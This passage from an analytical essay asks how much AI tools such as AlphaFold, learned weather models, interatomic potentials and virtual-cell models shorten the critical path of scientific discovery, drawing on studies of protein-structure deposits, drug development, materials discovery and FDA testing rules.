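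The models also treat a combination's value as known once someone has tried it. Arthur and Polak's program could check a circuit against every possible input, but scientists usually have to repeat a surprising result before others will rely on it. If every step needs a repeat that takes as long as the original work, the critical path takes twice as many years, but the graph would be no deeper in any of these models.

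None of these works fits its model to chain lengths in a real dependency graph. Doing so would require data on the same graph at several sizes, preferably with links someone has checked. Li and colleagues suggested comparing successive Mathlib releases, which could provide such data for formal mathematics, but experimental science would need its own test.

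## Checking whether a step was bypassed: AlphaFold

A bypass shortens a chain of discoveries by getting the output of a step without carrying out the step, whereas a shortcut removes the need for that output. The best-known example of a bypass is AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link to form it.

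People often claim that AI has bypassed a step, and five questions help to check such a claim:

1. What exactly was the step?
2. How long did it take, and what did it cost?
3. What did the replacement need?
4. How often is its output good enough?
5. Did later steps finish sooner?

The last question matters most for the limit on speed-up, since removing a step that had slack saves work but no time.

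### Solving a structure by experiment

A protein's shape helps determine what it does and which drugs can bind to it. Most researchers find the shape by X-ray crystallography. They purify the protein, search for conditions in which it forms crystals, and take the crystals to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern, and the researchers work out the protein's structure from that pattern. The main alternative, cryo-electron microscopy, needs no crystals but uses microscopes that cost millions of dollars.

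Determining a single protein structure by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Google DeepMind, which has an interest in making the old method look slow, gives several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where researchers have deposited structures since the 1970s, the median time from collecting the data to depositing the structure is 11 months. That includes any time the project sat idle, but not the time spent purifying the protein and growing the crystals.

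Between 2017 and early 2024, researchers deposited about 8,500 protein structures a year, excluding near-duplicates and Covid proteins. At that rate, they would need about 23,500 years to solve the structures of the 200 million proteins covered by AlphaFold's published predictions as of July 2022. The predictions are a huge saving in total work, but the critical path depends only on the structures that somebody was waiting for, and nobody was ever going to solve all 200 million by experiment.

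### From related sequences to a shape

Protein sequences are much easier to get than structures, because biologists can read them from DNA. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Christian Anfinsen's experiments, which showed that under the right conditions a protein's sequence contains the information needed to determine its structure. It was therefore possible in principle to predict structure from sequence.

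AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, gets most of its information from evolution. Many species have versions of the same protein with slightly different sequences. The program lines these up and looks for positions that tend to change together. Suppose positions 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a bulkier amino acid at position 12 may do less damage if another mutation puts a smaller one at position 87, so the two changes often occur in the same species. From such a pattern, the program can infer that the two positions are probably close together, although they are 75 places apart in the chain. Enough pairs like this restrict the possible shapes, much as a list of distances between towns restricts the possible maps.

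One part of the neural network works out these relationships, and a second part turns them into a three-dimensional model. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* explains that the program then feeds its output back in as input three times to improve the result.

Researchers have measured progress since 1994 through CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and assessors score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close enough to their true positions. The assessors had long considered a prediction that scored 90 to be as accurate as an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that the winner's average rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

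DeepMind published the code in July 2021, along with 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimentally determined structures then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now lists more than 260 million predictions.

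### Fifty years of structures

DeepMind needed the results of the slow step to build the bypass. It trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had found over 50 years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. These must be PDB entries, often several for one protein, and not 170,000 different proteins as Engadget describes them, because Hill and Stein count only about 130,000 unique structures even in 2026. At $100,000 each, 170,000 entries would have cost $17 billion. Many were probably cheaper variations on earlier work, but even a tenth of that is more than the American government spent on LIGO.

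AlphaFold also needed a vast number of sequences. Some came from metagenomics, which means sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* credits the computational biologist Martin Steinegger with suggesting a database of such sequences. The remaining prerequisites were computing power and better learning algorithms.

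Once trained, AlphaFold 2 doesn't need a similar structure to copy. Hill and Stein report that *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found that the program did nearly as well when experimental structures were withheld from its input. So building the program required the archive, but a given prediction doesn't depend on any particular structure in it.

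DeepMind may not have needed the whole archive. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 and found that about 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains gave almost the same accuracy early in training as the full set. The PDB had about 10,000 entries by 2000, but they were less varied than a random sample of today's archive, so they might not have been enough. Still, the result suggests that structures weren't the last prerequisite to become available. Sequence databases were far smaller in 2000, and AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a neural-network technique that became common only after 2017.

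The archive contained chains of dependent steps, but it was not a single 50-year chain, since many laboratories solved structures at the same time. Working out a protein's structure from its X-ray pattern is much easier if researchers can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. Researchers used this method for almost 90% of the X-ray structures in Hill and Stein's sample, so many of those structures would have been harder to solve before somebody had solved a similar one.

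### Predicting the shape without explaining the folding

When AlphaFold 2 won CASP in 2020, the competition's founder, John Moult, said that the protein folding problem was "in some sense" solved. The term covers both predicting a protein's final shape and explaining how the chain reaches it.

The second is hard because a chain has so many possible shapes. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them. If it tried 10^13 every second, it would need about 10^34 seconds to try them all, far longer than the age of the universe. Yet small proteins often fold in less than a second. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the folding, so it doesn't explain how proteins fold so quickly.

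A chemist who wants a molecule to fit into a pocket on a protein may need only the protein's final shape. Somebody who studies why proteins misfold and clump together in Alzheimer's disease may also need to know the folding process. A dependency graph should therefore have separate nodes for the shape and the process. AlphaFold bypassed many steps toward determining shapes but none toward understanding how proteins fold.

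### When a prediction is good enough

AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score, which is a good guide to accuracy on average. But in 2024 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with careful experiments and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. If a drug touches ten such amino acids and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or 35%. Errors probably cluster, so more than 35% of such sites would be free of them, but the score alone doesn't show which ones.

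Terwilliger and colleagues also argue that AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape. But proteins move, and they change shape when they attach to a drug, a metal ion or another protein. An experimenter can solve the structure of a protein with a particular drug attached, for example, and even an accurate prediction of the default shape would not show that structure.

AlphaFold 2 is also weak at predicting the effects of mutations. It relies on what a whole family of proteins has in common, so changing one amino acid often barely alters the prediction, even if the change would ruin the real protein. In 2023 DeepMind introduced a separate system, AlphaMissense, which estimates whether a mutation is harmful but doesn't predict the new shape.

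Newer systems have improved most on binding. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, but it does much worse on combinations unlike those in its training data. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs described a successor called IsoDDE. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the hardest cases in a test of proteins with small molecules attached, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic also claims 2.3 times as many accurate predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets.

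The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated these results. Even if they hold up, a success rate of 50% means chemists have to do the experiment before relying on a prediction, unless the program can indicate which predictions are right. The program could still save time by helping chemists choose which experiments to do first.

One of the company's examples is more impressive. For over 15 years, scientists assumed that the protein cereblon, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, had one site where drugs could act. A recent experiment found a second, hidden site. IsoDDE located both from the sequence alone. But the developers knew the experiment's result when they chose the example, so it would be more convincing if the program had found the second site before the experiment did.

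In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an open model called ESMFold2, along with 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. Biohub's team claims the model beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins attach to each other. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report some doubts in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. Steinegger wants to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because his team found the first ESMFold weak on them. Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that Biohub didn't compare ESMFold2 directly with some strong open competitors.

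Such work now happens mostly outside the original team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's authors to other projects by July 2026, and nearly a quarter had left the company.

### Experimenters kept going

Researchers have, on the whole, kept solving structures that AlphaFold predicts well, which suggests that predictions don't fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein found that deposits continued at the same rate after July 2021, or slightly faster. Leading journals also kept publishing the results. By early 2024, more than 60% of new deposits used data that researchers had collected after AlphaFold's release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

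Researchers also didn't move much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts with low confidence. The average confidence score for the proteins they worked on fell by only one point, when scores typically vary by more than ten. But Hill and Stein mention a 2026 study by Qian, which found that within narrow classes of protein, researchers did turn away from the best-predicted ones. Both results could be right if these shifts are too small to show up in the total.

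AlphaFold has clearly changed how specialists determine protein structures, though they may keep doing experiments simply because they prefer the work they are good at. Before 2021, researchers often couldn't use molecular replacement if their protein had no relative with a solved structure. Hill and Stein compared X-ray structures with and without a solved relative, and at first those with one were about 40 percentage points more likely to use the method. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. More than half of the structures that used molecular replacement without a solved relative now started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those that had one. In these cases researchers still did the experiment, but they no longer had to wait for somebody else to solve a similar protein.

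The other large evaluation seems to contradict the flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, matched on their earlier careers. The first group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. So many people were using AlphaFold that, if it had caused all of that increase, the total should have risen noticeably unless everyone else's output fell.

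The more likely explanation is that productive researchers were quicker to adopt AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu that found this, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule it out. They also count a citation as a sign of use, which overstates how many people relied on the program. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, although Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the method and the report.

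### Did later research finish sooner?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found much smaller differences in output at later stages of research. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers, and their laboratories 5.1% more, about the same as for other recent advances in the field. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article. But the researchers and laboratories who used AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations.

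Hill and Stein have a better way to separate AlphaFold's effect from researchers' choices. They compared how research changed for proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold and for those that didn't, leaving out papers that reported structures. Only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 well-studied proteins in the SwissProt database already had one. A predicted structure added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was new information that arrived almost overnight.

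The two groups followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. This is the best evidence that missing structures had been holding back some research.

But the increase is relative, so it could partly reflect biologists moving from one group of proteins to the other. The solved proteins had also attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the unsolved 92% accounted for only about 40% to 55% of the literature. Even if none of the additional papers displaced other research, a 16% to 25% rise in papers on the unsolved proteins would have increased the total by only about 6% to 14%. And a count of papers doesn't show whether any particular result came earlier than it otherwise would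 have.

Individual cases can show that more directly. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years trying to learn how an egg protein called Bouncer recognises sperm in zebrafish. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led the team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that Bouncer recognises. They confirmed this by experiment and published the result in 2024. Finding such a partner without a prediction could have taken much longer, but testing the idea still took laboratory time.

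*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) traces new and active ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. AlphaFold seems to have produced new concepts mainly within a small group of computational researchers. The paper offers some evidence that AlphaFold also had a broader effect, reviving nearly dormant research on proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve. The missing structure was probably a real prerequisite for that research.

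### What it saves on the way to a drug

Hill and Stein looked for a similar effect in early drug research, where chemists test which small molecules bind to a protein. They found no significant shift toward the previously unsolved proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the good drug targets, which would have left chemists with little use for the new ones. They cite an estimate that up to 4,500 proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Their preferred explanation is that nobody yet knows what many of the newly predicted proteins do in disease, and chemists won't invest in a target until somebody finds out.

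This is a critical-path problem. Suppose a drug designer needs to know a protein's role in a disease, which takes four years to establish, and its structure, which takes two years to solve. If both projects start together, the designer waits four years, the length of the longer project, and an instant prediction of the structure would save no time. If biologists start on the structure only after establishing the protein's role, the designer waits six years, and the prediction would save two of them.

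Hill and Stein say that the two kinds of research often went on in parallel, but with HIV one followed the other. Researchers first showed that the virus needed an enzyme called protease. This prompted others to solve the enzyme's structure, which they did in 1989. Chemists then designed saquinavir to block the enzyme, and US regulators approved it in 1995. Getting the structure instantly might have made the drug available sooner.

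Even when determining the structure is on the critical path, removing that step has a limited effect on total development time. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. The table shows the effect of different time savings on a 12-year path.

| What the prediction tools save | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the structure had slack | 12 | 1.00 |
| One year of solving the structure | 11 | 1.09 |
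| That year and 3.5 years of developing a candidate | 7.5 | 1.60 |

The last row overstates the time saved, because it counts the full 3.5 years even though researchers still have to make and test the proteins. Biohub (2026) says that developing one protein that binds tightly enough to a disease target to be a candidate usually takes three to four years, and that ESMFold2 completed the computer search for such proteins in days. A high proportion of the designs worked when the team made and tested them. The time remaining in every row includes the clinical trials.

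The clinical record is too short to check these numbers. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. According to The Pharma Letter, the company had not tested any of its molecules in humans by August 2026, though it expected to begin by the end of the year. In its November 2026 announcement of $5 billion in new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said its first drugs were still on their way to trials. Five years isn't unusually long for that stage, so this is evidence of neither a failure of the tools nor a large speed-up.

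Other companies are further along. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which relies on other outlets' reports, listed no AI-discovered drug with full approval from US regulators as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence of how much time structure prediction saves.

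## Replacing experiments with simulations and learned models

AlphaFold is a surrogate model, a fast model that researchers train on experiments or simulations and then use in their place. A good surrogate can save thousands of tests, but it can't shorten the remaining ones, or in Amodei's terms, reduce their latency. A thousand month-long trials run one after another take 83 years, and a surrogate that cuts them to ten reduces that to ten months. Even a perfect surrogate can't get the total below one month unless people are willing to act without a final trial.

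### Deciding whether a model can replace an experiment

Researchers first need to know which decision the model has to support, because a model that is good enough for one decision could be dangerous for another. Picking 200 molecules out of 10,000 for testing requires only a rough ranking, but choosing the first dose to give a volunteer requires an estimate with a reliable margin of error.

They then check whether the new cases resemble the training data, because learned models are usually much more accurate between known cases than beyond them. A prediction about an alloy whose elements never appear together in the training data deserves more suspicion than one about a small variation on a known alloy.

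The third step is to measure the model's errors on experiments that the developers held out of training. These experiments should differ from the training data in the same way as the cases people care about. If chemists want to use the model on new families of molecules, the developers should hold out whole families, since a random sample would include close relatives of the training molecules. They should also compare the model's errors with those of a very simple method, such as always predicting the average.

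Finally, somebody tests the chosen candidates physically. This catches mistakes that the model shares with the data used to check it.

### A screening example

Suppose chemists have 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 100 are good. They use a model to choose 200 to test, and 80 of those are good. They run 98% fewer tests than if they had tested every molecule, but miss 20 of the 100 good ones.

If each test takes a week, the calendar time saved depends on how many tests can run at once. The last column assumes a one-year trial follows the tests.

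| How the tests run | Weeks without the model | Weeks with the model | Speed-up | Speed-up including the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 40 |
| One at a time, stopping at the first good molecule (average) | 99 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 100 at a time | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 at a time | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| All at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out the time needed to build the model.

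The 20 lost molecules could matter more than the time saved. If the best molecule is equally likely to be any of the 100 good ones, the chemists have a 20% chance of losing it. The chance is probably higher if the best molecule works in an unusual way, because the training data would contain little like it. To find the lost molecules, the chemists would have to test about 490 rejected molecules for each good one, more than twice as many as they tested originally.

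The example also shows why the decision has to come first. The model wrongly selects 120 molecules and wrongly rejects 20, so it is right 98.6% of the time, but a useless model that rejects every molecule would be right 99% of the time.

### Weather forecasting

Surrogates have probably done best in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses physics to calculate how it will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the target date. Learned models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics-based model. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained on 39 years of this data. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while a conventional forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer. It beat the leading European forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

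The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own learned model into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The learned model still starts from the conventional system's estimate of the current weather, so it replaces only one step of forecasting.

Weather forecasting has two advantages that few other fields share. Its archive covers the whole planet for decades, and forecasters can check every forecast just by waiting for the weather to arrive. But checking a forecast takes as long as the period it covers, which is ten days for a ten-day forecast and 30 years for a 30-year climate projection, so researchers can't establish trust in a learned climate model in the same way.

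Even in weather forecasting, learned models can fail on conditions unlike those in their training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained a learned model after removing all the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from its data. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the European physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than several leading learned models. An average score can hide this weakness because record-breaking weather is rare, but that is often when people most need a forecast.

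### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate materials and molecules by calculating the forces between atoms. The accurate method is a quantum calculation whose computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long. A learned interatomic potential approximates these calculations, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

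In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of more than 100 million quantum calculations, which had taken six billion processor-hours. That is almost 700,000 years on a single processor, but the calculations didn't depend on one another, so the critical path was short. Berkeley Lab says potentials trained on such data can give results of the same quality about 10,000 times faster.

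A low average error doesn't guarantee a usable simulation. Xiang Fu and colleagues showed in *Forces are not Enough* (2023) that potentials with accurate forces on held-out examples could still produce unstable simulations. Small errors push the atoms into arrangements unlike those in the training data, and the errors grow larger there. Bowen Deng and colleagues found a related fault in three widely used potentials, which made materials seem too soft because most of the training examples had atoms near their resting positions. Adding a small amount of training data largely corrected this.

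### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

Weather models and learned potentials replace slower calculations. Materials discovery is harder because somebody eventually has to make the material.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which were predicted to be stable. Over 80% of its proposals passed a check for stability, up from about 1% in earlier work. That check was a quantum calculation, not a laboratory test, so the improvement isn't directly comparable to the one in the screening example. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals by then. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make a random sample.

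Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that made them unsuitable for products. Their objection is mostly to using predicted stability to decide which materials might be useful. A battery material must be stable to be useful, but stability is far from sufficient.

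The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, did try to make new materials. Its team reported in the same month making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% produced their target. Robots can raise throughput, but each recipe still needed hours in a furnace.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the product was probably a known compound in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions were based on each kind having its own fixed position. The A-Lab's defenders answered that the main aim was to show that a laboratory could run itself, which it did.

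The mistake seems to have come from the final check, in which software identified the products by comparing their X-ray patterns with patterns calculated from the predicted structures. An ordered compound and its disordered version can have very similar patterns, so a check that relied on the predictions was bad at catching this error. Human specialists caught it later, but they took far more than 17 days to publish their analysis.

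### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. Biologists usually measure such responses with Perturb-seq, an experiment in which they turn down many genes, one per cell, and record how the activity of thousands of other genes changes.

In August 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple prediction methods. One simple method estimated the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each alone. None of the seven models beat it. Genes do interact, so the models had apparently failed to learn how interactions make the combined effect differ from the sum.

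The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, then ran a public contest with held-out measurements of human stem cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 300 teams submitted final entries and that the models were not "consistently outperforming naive baselines" on every measure. Almost every model had a larger average error across all genes than a baseline that predicted the average cell. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a 15th-place entry based on a method first published in 1970.

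This isn't quite as bad as it sounds. Arc points out that much of the average error reflects noise in the measurements, which no model could predict. The models improved a lot at telling the effects of different genes apart and at identifying which genes would change. *VCBench* (2026) likewise notes that simple linear models can match overall trends while making large errors about which genes a particular change affects. But teams could raise the score for telling effects apart by making all their predicted changes larger, so some of the apparent progress may have come from optimising the score.

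The second contest was closer to what biologists need. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any response from those cells in the contest data. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced that it had won with the predictions that most closely matched the hidden measurements. It credited its own dataset, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The announcement gives no scores and no comparison with simple baselines, so it doesn't show that the model could replace an experiment.

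Replacing Perturb-seq might also save less time than it seems, because one experiment already measures hundreds of genes at once, which is close to the bottom row of the screening table. A model would help more with cells that biologists can't easily grow or alter, where the alternative is no measurement.

The training data could take years to collect. Biohub said in April 2026 that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists, and committed $500 million over five years to the problem. Laboratories can collect most of that data in parallel. But if the model needs a new measuring technique, as Biohub expects, the time to develop that technique is part of the critical path.

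### What regulators accept

A substitute for a drug safety test saves time only if regulators accept its results. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which proposes replacing some animal tests with computer models, tests on human cells, and organ chips (small devices that contain living tissue). The goal is to make animal tests the exception by 2030, and possibly by 2028, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026).

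Draft guidance from March 2026 sets out a procedure similar to the one above. Developers should define the decision their method supports and show that the method is relevant to human biology, gives reliable and repeatable results, and is good enough for that decision. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) adds that the FDA may consider a method as part of the evidence even if nobody has formally validated it.

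In September 2026 the FDA also issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026). It should take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. The agency also published 25 examples of uses of the new methods, but it may accept a method for one drug and not for another.

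FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) rates all eight of the roadmap's first-year goals as achieved or exceeded. The ratings are generous. For one "achieved" goal, an open database of toxicity results, the agency has built only the foundation. The first AI tool it qualified helps pathologists score liver biopsies in clinical trials, which is useful but doesn't replace an experiment. Computer models made up 49% of the new methods that companies submitted over 15 years, but this figure doesn't show how many decisions relied on them. Validated alternatives exist for skin reactions and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus.

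The clearest time saving is for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of drug. Under another draft guidance, companies can often replace a six-month monkey study with a three-month study and other evidence. The FDA says developing such a drug takes up to nine years, so cutting three months would speed up development by a factor of only about 1.03. If the six-month study would have run alongside early human trials, shortening it might save no time.

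Animal tests are surrogates too, and they can fail badly. In 2006, six volunteers took the antibody TGN1412, which had not harmed monkeys at up to 500 times the human dose. All six had life-threatening immune reactions within minutes. The FDA says that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But the 2015 study it cites on TGN1412 found that whole-blood tests predicted the reaction to that antibody poorly, so using human material doesn't guarantee a better surrogate.

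The FDA also argues that more than 90% of drugs that seem safe in animals never win approval. Matthew Bailey, who heads an association that defends animal research, told Fierce Biotech that only 9.6% of drugs tested in humans win approval, so animal studies do about as well as human trials. These are the same statistic, because the drugs that enter human trials have already passed animal tests. It is a poor measure of how well animal tests detect danger, since many drugs fail because they don't work. Bailey also asked for the success rate of drugs developed with only the new methods, which is more reasonable because that rate would show whether the replacements do better.

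### Simulations with their own critical path

An experiment run on a computer can still require a long chain of steps. To simulate a protein, a computer calculates the forces on all the atoms, works out where they will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and repeats. Simulating one millisecond takes 10^12 steps, which is more than three years of computing at 10,000 steps a second. Extra processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they can't start a step until the previous one has finished. A learned potential needs much less computation per step than a quantum calculation, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

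Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems are inherently serial. They call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic units can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, N, and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log N. They call all other problems inherently serial. For a problem with a million inputs, log2 N is about 20, so a depth of (log2 N)² would be about 400 layers.

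Their argument that the motion of many particles is inherently serial relies on a 1982 thought experiment by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, who showed that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls could, if suitably arranged, carry out any computation. If parallel computing could greatly speed up predictions for every such arrangement, it could therefore also greatly speed up every computation that an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

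Parallel computation can sometimes substitute for sequential computation, but the amount of hardware needed quickly becomes impractical. A computer could guess whole histories at random and check every step of each guess at the same time. If each step has two possible outcomes, it would need about a million guesses for 20 steps and about 10^30 for 100 steps.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their argument. First, it concerns the hardest cases, and parallel methods may work for most of the cases that scientists meet in practice. A glass of water obeys the same mechanics as the billiard balls, but nobody has arranged its molecules into a computer. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough. The hypothesis therefore rules out an exact shortcut that works for every case, but not a learned model that is usually close.

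### Jumping over time steps

Weather forecasting shows how much a learned model can shorten such a chain. The European physics-based model moves forward 7.5 minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. GraphCast moves forward six hours at a time, so it needs only 40. It learned to take these longer steps from reanalysis data, which contain many thousands of examples of weather states six hours apart.

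Pangu-Weather, which Huawei published in 2023, has separate models for forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. To forecast 56 hours ahead, it runs the 24-hour model twice, the 6-hour model once and the 1-hour model twice. Errors have fewer chances to build up over these five runs than over 56 runs of the 1-hour model.

The loss of accuracy depends on what people want to know. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise average squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected error shows a storm at half strength over both. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, reduces this problem by producing many separate forecasts, each with the storm in one place.

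Jumps can also leave out physics. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions and found that the differences grew more slowly than they would in the real atmosphere. If the model were right, people could predict the weather indefinitely by measuring it well enough. With starting errors as large as today's, the model behaved realistically. So the missing physics hardly affects daily forecasts, but it would invalidate a study of how far ahead anyone can forecast.

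In chemistry, Timewarp (2023), from Microsoft Research and academic colleagues, learned to simulate chains of two to four amino acids in jumps of 100,000 to a million femtoseconds. To keep the results accurate, the program checks each proposed jump against the known physics and rejects many of them. Skipping the check makes it faster but distorts how often each molecular shape appears.

BioEmu, another Microsoft system, directly generates the shapes that a protein tends to adopt, without simulating its motion over time. Its reported error is typically about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which at room temperature changes the estimated ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five. That may be accurate enough to discover that a hidden pocket exists, but not to calculate precisely how often it opens. BioEmu also can't show how long a protein takes to change shape. Its training data included slow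 conventional simulations covering about 200 milliseconds of protein motion, which had to be run first.

A learned jump therefore works best when researchers want a typical outcome, have many examples of similar jumps and don't need to know what happened in between. If they need an exact answer, they can use the fast model to guess the state at, say, 100 moments and run accurate simulations of all the intervals between them in parallel. They then correct the guesses and repeat until the intervals join up. This method, called parareal, dates from 2001. If the guesses are good enough that it needs only five rounds, the speed-up could approach 20 times. In the worst case it needs 100 rounds, as many as there are intervals, and saves no time.

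## Testing whether AI can skip intermediate results

A weather model that jumps six hours at a time skips steps within one calculation. If AI could skip whole discoveries in the same way, it could shorten the critical path by years.

Suppose scientists have reached result A, need five years to get from A to B, and then need three more to get from B to C. If AI does the work for B in one year, C arrives after four years instead of eight, but AI has only made one step faster. A bypass like AlphaFold supplies the output of B almost at once, so C can arrive after about three years. A shortcut lets scientists reach C without that output. Shortcuts can be slow, and here one saves time only if the new route from A to C takes less than eight years.

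### Why shortcuts might be common or rare

One reason to expect shortcuts is that the historical route to a discovery may not have been the only one. Someone who knew only modern vaccines would probably list germ theory as a prerequisite for vaccination, but Edward Jenner developed smallpox vaccination without it. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, and found that the boy then resisted smallpox. Scientists didn't establish that microbes cause disease until the second half of the 1800s.

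But his shortcut led to only one vaccine. It worked because smallpox happened to have a mild relative, and it gave little hint of how to make vaccines against other diseases. The next vaccine for a human disease was Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine of 1885, which he made after learning to weaken microbes in the laboratory. A shortcut around B makes C possible sooner, but it doesn't help with a later result that also needs B.

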